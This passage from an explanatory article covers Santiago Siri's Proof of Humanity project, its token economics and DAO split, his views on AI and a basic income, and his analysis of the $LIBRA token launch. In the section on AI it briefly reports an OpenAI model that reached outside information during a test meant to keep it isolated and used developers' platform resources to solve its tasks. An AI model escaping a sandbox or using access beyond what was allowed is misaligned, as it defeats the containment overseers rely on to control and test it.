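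These sums were small for a basic income. The ether vault reached its limit at 400 ETH, then worth about $1.7 million. Even at a generous 10 percent interest rate, half the interest would have been $84,000 a year, or 50 cents a month for each of 14,000 people. Buterin's one-time purchase came to about $14 per person.

Siri wanted each person to receive $200 to $300 a month, which required a token price of 28 to 42 cents. If 20,000 people sold all their tokens at that price, buyers would have to spend $4 million to $6 million a month, and twice that if membership doubled. People who kept their tokens would reduce how much buyers had to spend immediately, but they had a financial reason to keep them only if they expected somebody to pay more later.

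Members could also vote to change the rate of issue. At the launch, Siri contrasted this with currencies whose users have no say while their issuers print billions, according to El Cronista. His point about accountability was reasonable, but issuing half as many tokens at twice the price brings in no more money.

Siri accepted that the project needed more, telling the 2021 conference that the challenge was to make the token valuable and keep it valuable. He later told Time that rewards for investors had only been meant to get the network started. The team was considering destroying more tokens and seeking regular support from the wider Ethereum economy, and he saw falling markets as a time to keep building. He has since argued that AI should help pay for a basic income. The token could distribute a basic income, but it needed a source of money to fund one. All of these ideas except the last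 depend on cryptocurrency investors continuing to give or lend that money, on a far larger scale than they had.

The UBI token worked better as a reward for joining. In July 2023 *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*, a post from the Kleros side, called it "extremely useful" for attracting registrants but said its founder seemed to have abandoned it. This was one side's view after a bitter quarrel, but nobody had built an economy around the token by then.

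### Accounts under someone else's control

A jury can compare two videos to see whether they show the same person, but it cannot easily tell who controls the account. Members used the word "puppeteer" for someone who gets other people to register and keeps control of their accounts.

At April 2022 prices, this could be profitable. A year's tokens were worth about $350. A puppeteer who put up somebody's deposit would get it back and lose only about $80 in fees, which left roughly $270 to divide with the person in the video. The puppeteer would also gain an extra vote. The large deposit may have helped puppeteers, because people who couldn't afford it needed a sponsor. The review's test was that membership should be worth more to people than they could get by selling it. Registration therefore failed that test whenever an applicant was too poor to join alone.

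Berman and Siri warned in their 2020 review that a market in Idena accounts might develop. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) later found, in *Compressed to 0*, that hidden pools of accounts had emerged there rapidly, most of them controlled by puppeteers who at best paid people to keep proving they were unique. Idena used live puzzles instead of public videos, so its numbers don't carry over to Proof of Humanity, but both systems have the same weakness, because a real, unique person can pass either test on someone else's behalf.

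*HIP 55* proposed banning puppeteers from Proof of Humanity and letting challengers remove their accounts. Challengers would have to make a case but would not need complete proof. The critic of Kleros objected that jurors could then seize deposits on suspicion, and that the rule would most hurt poor people who registered in groups with somebody's help. The worry was fair, because a charity and a puppeteer may look the same from outside. But the critic acknowledged that a well-funded organizer could bring in enough real people to take over the project's votes. The proposal failed, and according to the critic, Lesaege then called for the project to split.

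### The vote to split

Proof of Humanity operated as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members make decisions through votes tied to a blockchain. Unusually for a DAO, it gave each registered person one vote instead of allocating votes by token holdings. Members debated proposals on a forum and voted on the website Snapshot. A Mission Board carried out decisions that software could not. Siri and Herb Stephens of Democracy Earth sat on the first board with Lesaege and Ast.

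MEDLab's case study *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026) attributes the DAO's troubles to conflicting aims and a weak process for settling them. Members argued in competing Telegram groups and disputed who should run them, while the two founding organizations disagreed on the board itself. The token's fall added to the tension.

Siri's allies wanted cheaper and easier registration, more emphasis on the basic income and a court that did not depend on Kleros. They argued that Kleros had a conflict of interest because disputes brought business to its court. Lesaege's side put the registry's security first. He denied wanting disputes for their own sake and complained that the DAO spent too much time on governance and too little on building.

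The quarrel turned personal in October 2022 at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. *HIP-72* (ludoviko.eth, v4len.eth and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing Lesaege from the board, accusing him of aggressively confronting Siri over a talk and obstructing proposals he disliked. Lesaege denied interrupting the talk. He said he had protested when the introduction credited Siri with launching Proof of Humanity, and that Siri had later shouted at him. He also pointed out that Siri had once restricted who could post proposals for a vote. A reply from Siri's side said this was to stop a flood of spam. The exchange does not settle whose account of Devcon is right. In November, members abolished the board with 95.3 percent in favor (*HIP-75*, 2022).

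By then Lesaege and Siri had agreed to part. *HIP-74* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, 2022), which they co-wrote under their account names, proposed a "peaceful fork" into two registries. Both would recognize everyone already on the list, and each would receive half of the treasury. The Kleros side, "Origin", would use Ethereum and a cheaper network called Gnosis, while Siri's side, "Open", would start on Polygon, another cheap network. The plan passed an early vote by 366 to 153, a small turnout for a registry of nearly 20,000, and received final approval in November.

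MEDLab dates the split to 2022, but the vote that year only authorized it. In 2023 the Origin side pressed the Open side to finish its preparations because half of the registrations were about to expire. The Open side answered that it would be ready when it was ready, and pointed to its draft constitution and published code. In July, *HIP-84* (drlorente97.eth, 2023) proposed canceling the split on the grounds that there was "no evidence" that the Open project existed. That was an overstatement, given the draft and the code, but the Open side had no working registry. The proposal won 91.1 percent in its first vote. Some on the Origin side opposed it because the separation had let them work in relative peace.

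More than a year after the DAO's split into two camps was approved, *HIP-85* proposed a six-month deadline. If only one camp was ready by then, it would keep the treasury and its registry would become the official one. The Kleros camp launched its second version on Ethereum and Gnosis, with a new constitution and voting system. MEDLab found in April 2026 that only this version still seemed active. There is no sign that Siri's camp ever produced a working registry.

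The surviving version has also replaced Siri's token. During 2025 its developers connected the registry to Circles, a different basic-income currency, according to Kleros (2026). In January 2026 they offered free Kleros tokens to people in the new registry, capped at the first 10,000.

### Public faces and generated video

Proof of Humanity publishes each member's face beside an Ethereum address, so anyone who recognizes the face can look up that person's payments. At the launch, some people complained that it was a trap for identifying cryptocurrency owners. Videos could also carry hidden location data. Siri's allies accused Lesaege of neglecting this problem. Lesaege said that recording in the browser avoided it and that removing the data from uploaded files had proved difficult.

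Siri told Time that faces had to be public so that anyone could check the registry. He hoped cryptography would let members prove their right to vote without revealing which vote was theirs. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, replied that even secure voting schemes do not solve the problems of bribery and coercion. In 2025 Kleros completed a first version of a program to separate members' identities from their later activity. The program should help keep payments and votes private, but members' faces would remain public.

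Generated video threatens the registry more directly. Kleros cited deepfakes as a reason for creating it, and Jaza called the video test a bet that the technology would not improve enough to pass. That bet now looks lost, because OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, both released in 2025, can produce short clips of realistic people speaking with matching sound. A registration video would be easy to fake, since it needs only a face, a fixed sentence and an address that ordinary editing could add. Proof of Humanity's *Unlocking New Possibilities*, on the project's website, still calls the system "AI-resistant". Kleros's account of its work on the registry in 2025 mentions no new check on videos.

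The best remaining defense is a voucher who has met the applicant in person, as the rules required. But Santens advised people who knew no members to join a Zoom meeting, where a voucher would also judge a face on a screen. In 2023, the Kleros side suggested extra vouchers for suspicious accounts and live video interviews. Interviews would slow mass registration, though software can now alter a face during a call. A fake that got into the original registry was also fairly safe until renewal, because nobody earned a reward for exposing it before then.

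World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb instead of judging faces. Irises are much better than faces for finding duplicates in a large registry, and World has enrolled millions of people. But everyone must trust that the devices scan real eyes. Siri raised this objection in January 2022, without naming the company. He told Time that if he scanned eyes, he could not rule out a venture capital firm taking over the network with 80 million fake ones. He preferred faces because anyone could audit them. The objection is serious for scanners that outsiders cannot check, but public auditing protects a registry only while people can recognize a fake face. Iris scans do not stop people from renting out their accounts either. Siri did not expect one system to win and told Time that there might be several, each for a different purpose.

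## Public statements on AI and the $LIBRA affair, from 2023

From 2023 Siri appeared in the press more often as a commentator than as a founder. He already had a popular podcast, *La Última Frontera*, which explains technology to Spanish speakers, according to the Buenos Aires Times interview *Santiago Siri: 'As a programmer, I'm seriously threatened by Artificial Intelligence'* (October 2023). In the interview he praised Elon Musk and called cryptocurrency, trap music and the national football team a "holy trinity" that would save Argentina. He was cheerful about most things but more worried about AI.

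### The case for a basic income paid by AI

Siri, a programmer himself, first said that AI programs better than most programmers and that he felt seriously threatened by a technology for the first time. He supported the claim about programming only with his own experience, and it was too strong in 2023. AI models could write short programs quickly, but that same month researchers published SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in public software projects, and the best model solved fewer than 5 percent of them.

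The claim is much easier to defend now. 24con's *Llegará un momento en que no usar Inteligencia Artificial…* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Siri cited an OpenAI model that got outside information during a test meant to keep it isolated, then used resources on developers' platforms to solve the problems it had been set. Doing this takes far more technical skill than writing a short program.

He then argued that AI affects virtually every kind of work, giving as examples that it also writes music and articles and interprets contracts. These are all jobs done at a keyboard, so they provide little evidence about nursing or construction, but companies have since begun to automate other kinds of work. By July 2026 Microsoft had more than 25 AI agents and applications in its own supply chains and aimed to pass 100 agents during the year, according to Fabbretti (2026), in *Santiago Siri anticipa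 la próxima revolución empresarial*. An agent is a program that plans and carries out the steps toward a goal instead of only answering questions. Microsoft's agents forecast demand, manage spare parts and choose delivery routes.

Siri then said that many people would lose their jobs or have to move to other work. He gave no evidence for this, and it doesn't follow from the previous step. A job consists of many tasks, and a company that automates some of them may cut staff, take on more business or give people other things to do. Microsoft's count of agents doesn't show how many people they replaced, if any, either.

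Siri concluded that projects were needed in which AI helps finance a basic income. This was the least developed part of his argument. People who lose their jobs could receive unemployment pay or retraining, which would cost much less than paying everyone. A basic income makes more sense if job losses are so widespread or unpredictable that targeted help would miss many people, but he did not argue that they would be.

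Siri also did not say how AI would fund a basic income. A government could tax AI companies or own shares in them, or the companies could donate. The choice matters in Argentina because the largest AI companies are in the United States and China, where its government cannot easily tax them. Paying each of Argentina's roughly 46 million people $200 a month, the minimum Siri had wanted the UBI token to provide, would cost about $110 billion a year. Still, AI companies could provide the funding that the token lacked, because they earn money from customers.

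### Later statements on AI

By 2026 Siri sounded more optimistic about work. At an industrial fair in Comodoro Rivadavia, a city in Patagonia, he said that people had also feared the printing press, computers and the internet, and called this fear a natural reaction to change. He argued that human needs are infinite, so new kinds of work will keep appearing. Jornada's *La IA puede ver pero no puede mirar* (2026) reported the talk in October.

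This doesn't contradict his earlier forecast, since new jobs can appear while many people lose old ones, but the change of emphasis is large. The new argument also has a gap, because infinite needs guarantee work for people only if people are the ones who meet them. If AI can learn the new jobs as well as the old, demand can keep growing without much more employment. Siri did name something he thought AI could not supply. He said a camera can film a child playing football, but that isn't the same as having a father watch. This is a good example of something people value from other people, but it isn't paid work.

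He has also promoted AI to businesses. According to Fabbretti, Siri told the logistics company Movant that AI agents could remove internal paperwork that still depends on emails, forms and manual updates. He also recommended digital twins, computer models of a real warehouse, fleet or supply chain that receive up-to-date data from it. A company could use one to simulate a port closure before rerouting any trucks. Siri expects AI translation to help small companies enter foreign markets.

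In November 2026 Siri used several AI tools in front of an audience in San Juan to create SOLPISTO, a fictional brand of pistachio products. SanJuan8 reported the event under the headline *Por qué en cinco años los agentes de IA trabajarán por nosotros* ("Why AI agents will work for us in five years"). That prediction is too cautious for some office work, given what Microsoft's agents were already doing.

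Siri told his interviewer that he had once consulted a chatbot about a fever in the middle of the night before speaking to his doctor. He said AI could support a doctor's judgment but not replace it, because a model lacks the full clinical context and cannot take responsibility for a diagnosis. 24con's headline featured the prediction that not using AI would one day count as malpractice, an idea Siri discussed but credited to a doctor he trusts.

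In the same interview, Siri said that regulators write rules for one generation of models, and by the time they finish, the technology has gained new abilities. He thought the OpenAI incident meant people needed to discuss what controls future models would need, and noted that the US government was becoming more involved in releases of models with advanced hacking skills. The delay he described is a real problem, but mostly for rules that list particular abilities. A law can instead require companies to test every new model, whatever its abilities. Siri proposed no rule of his own. He also took no position in any of these statements on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

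### A token launched in 23 minutes

On February 14, 2025, President Javier Milei posted on X about $LIBRA, a new token that was supposed to finance small Argentine businesses. His post included the token's address on the Solana blockchain, which buyers needed to find it. The price shot up and then collapsed within hours. Milei deleted the post and said he had not known the details of the project.

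The fullest public explanation of the launch came 11 days later, at a meeting of the Chamber of Deputies' communications committee. The transcript, published by the Cámara de Diputados (2025), includes a timeline from Fernando Molina, a data engineer at the research company Blockworks. At 6:38 p.m. the creators issued one billion tokens. At 6:51 they opened a pool, a market run by software in which anyone could exchange $LIBRA for other currencies. According to Molina, nobody bought any until exactly 7:01. Over the next 22 seconds, until Milei's post appeared, 74 wallets made 87 purchases worth $13.5 million.

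Guido Zatloukal, president of the Blockchain Argentina Foundation, called what followed a "rug pull". In a rug pull, the creators of a token keep most of the supply and find somebody famous to promote it. The price rises as the public buys. The creators then sell their own tokens and withdraw the other currencies from the pool, leaving buyers with tokens that hardly anybody wants. Zatloukal counted more than 45,000 wallets or transactions in the first hour.

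Some reports wrongly valued the theft at about $4.5 billion, a figure that comes from multiplying all one billion tokens by the highest price anyone paid. Molina pointed out that this much money had never been in circulation, so nobody could have stolen it.

### What Siri read from the blockchain

Siri first analyzed the launch on Radio Rivadavia. According to El Cronista, he said 60 percent of the tokens had gone to two addresses and 50 percent to one, which he called "very sloppy". He also pointed to suspicious trades before Milei's announcement and to people who made millions within hours.

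Siri's figure of 50 percent was probably correct but less damning than it sounded. Molina told the committee that half of all the tokens were locked in a smart contract until 2027, and this contract is almost certainly the single address Siri meant. Nobody could sell those tokens, so they did not cause the collapse. Molina still saw a clear warning sign in the distribution of the rest, where one wallet could hold 20 percent of the supply.

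The early trades are stronger evidence. Programs called snipers automatically buy new tokens the moment they go on sale, without inside information. If the market was open from 6:51, as Molina said, ordinary snipers would have bought then, but dozens of wallets bought within the same few seconds ten minutes later. Many tokens are called Libra, and nothing on the blockchain connected this one with Milei, so the buyers had little reason to spend an average of $180,000 per wallet unless they had inside information. Siri told the deputies that the finding was "almost extraordinary" and that courts in Argentina and the United States should look into it. He misremembered it slightly, describing 74 transactions worth millions each.

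None of this identifies the buyers. Zatloukal explained that he could own 20 or 50 wallets, so 74 wallets might belong to 74 people or to two. Siri had faced the same problem for years in voting. In this case, though, investigators had another source, because companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually check their customers' documents, and a court can ask for those records.

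Siri used this method to describe where the money had gone. About $100 million was in four wallets that Hayden Mark Davis, an American businessman behind the launch, said he controlled. Moving funds from three of the wallets required signatures from two of three authorized people. Two of these signers had received money from the exchange Kraken and the third from Bybit, so Siri advised investigators to ask both companies who had sent it.

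A deputy then asked what the wallets were called. Siri said the three were labeled "Milei", "VladMilei" and "Milei CATA", but immediately added that this proved only that somebody had labeled them that way. Someone could have chosen the president's name because Milei owned the wallets, because the project traded on his fame, or to incriminate him. The labels are therefore no evidence that he owned the wallets or received anything from them.

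### Siri's evidence to the committee

Siri told the deputies that he had come as a citizen and had no political purpose. In December 2024 he had tried to arrange a meeting between Milei and Vitalik Buterin through Demian Reidel, an adviser to the president whom he knew personally. The request was turned down, which Siri compared to refusing to meet Lionel Messi. He also said that on January 30 he had tried to warn people about Davis on social media, after searching for him on Google and finding nothing. Frustration over the refusal may have influenced his criticism of Milei's advisers, but it doesn't affect the blockchain data, which others could check.

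Siri said that prices can rise and fall in any market, but that $LIBRA could be a fraud if some buyers had used privileged information to profit from small investors who bought in after the post.

Much of the meeting was about whether President Milei had promoted $LIBRA or, as he maintained, merely shared it. Siri proposed three tests. A post looks more like promotion if it contains a call to action such as a link or a token's address, if its language is not neutral, and if the person posting benefits financially. He thought Milei's post met the first test because it included the token's address and a link to the project's website. He declined to judge the second, saying only that the wording was typical of Milei's rallying cries. He had no information on the third and suggested that Davis might.

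These tests are sensible, but his account of US law made the case sound simpler than it was. He said that anyone who publicly asks people to invest must first report the offer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and cited fines against Kim Kardashian and the boxer Floyd Mayweather. Both had concealed that they were paid to promote tokens, so their cases depended on the third test, which he could not answer for Milei. Gustavo Nigohosian, an accountant who also spoke, doubted that $LIBRA was a security. Two days later, SEC staff said that typical memecoins, tokens people buy as a joke or a gamble, are not securities, although a token sold as a way to finance businesses is a less typical case.

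When a deputy asked whether Milei had broken the public ethics law, Siri said he was not a lawyer and had used AI to find the relevant parts. He listed possible abuse of privileged information and breaches of three articles, but did not share the AI's verdict and left the judgment to specialists. At least one item on his list was wrong. He said article 16 covered diligence and responsibility in office, but it deals with how the law's conflict-of-interest rules fit with those for particular posts.

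His advice on preserving evidence was also too simple. He said investigators could run a Solana node, one of the computers that keep the shared record, and download the complete history in a couple of hours. An ordinary node stores only recent entries, and the full history is far too large to copy that quickly. Investigators could still save the relevant transactions or get them from an archive. The project's website was easier to lose, since its owners could take it down at any time.

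Siri ended his opening statement by urging Argentina to adopt bitcoin, as El Salvador had, or build a national reserve of it. He suggested mining it with gas that oil producers at Vaca Muerta, a large field in Patagonia, would otherwise burn off. CriptoNoticias reported that he faulted buyers for ignoring the motto "verify, don't trust", but in the transcript he uses it only to praise what blockchains make possible.

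### Findings and court rulings

The committee could not decide who was responsible. Its chair, Pablo Carro, said the meeting was meant to inform deputies, not to investigate. The speakers disagreed. Laureano Bielsa, a lawyer, argued that there would have been no fraud without Milei, but that only a court could determine whether he had known of it. Nigohosian found it hard to believe that a president who wanted to hide something would post it to millions of people. That is a fair point about the post, but the people who bought the token beforehand could have hidden their plans from Milei as well as from the public.

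In June 2025 the Anti-Corruption Office, part of the executive branch that Milei heads, found that he had posted in a personal capacity and had not broken the ethics law. In November an opposition-led investigative commission of the Chamber of Deputies concluded that his help had been indispensable to an alleged fraud. These findings could both be true, because the first concerns whether he acted as president and the second concerns the effect he had.

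Neither body is a court, and when the commission reported, no court had found Milei or Davis guilty. The best-known ruling until then was procedural. In August 2025, in a lawsuit that buyers had brought in New York, a federal judge released about $57 million that she had frozen earlier that year.
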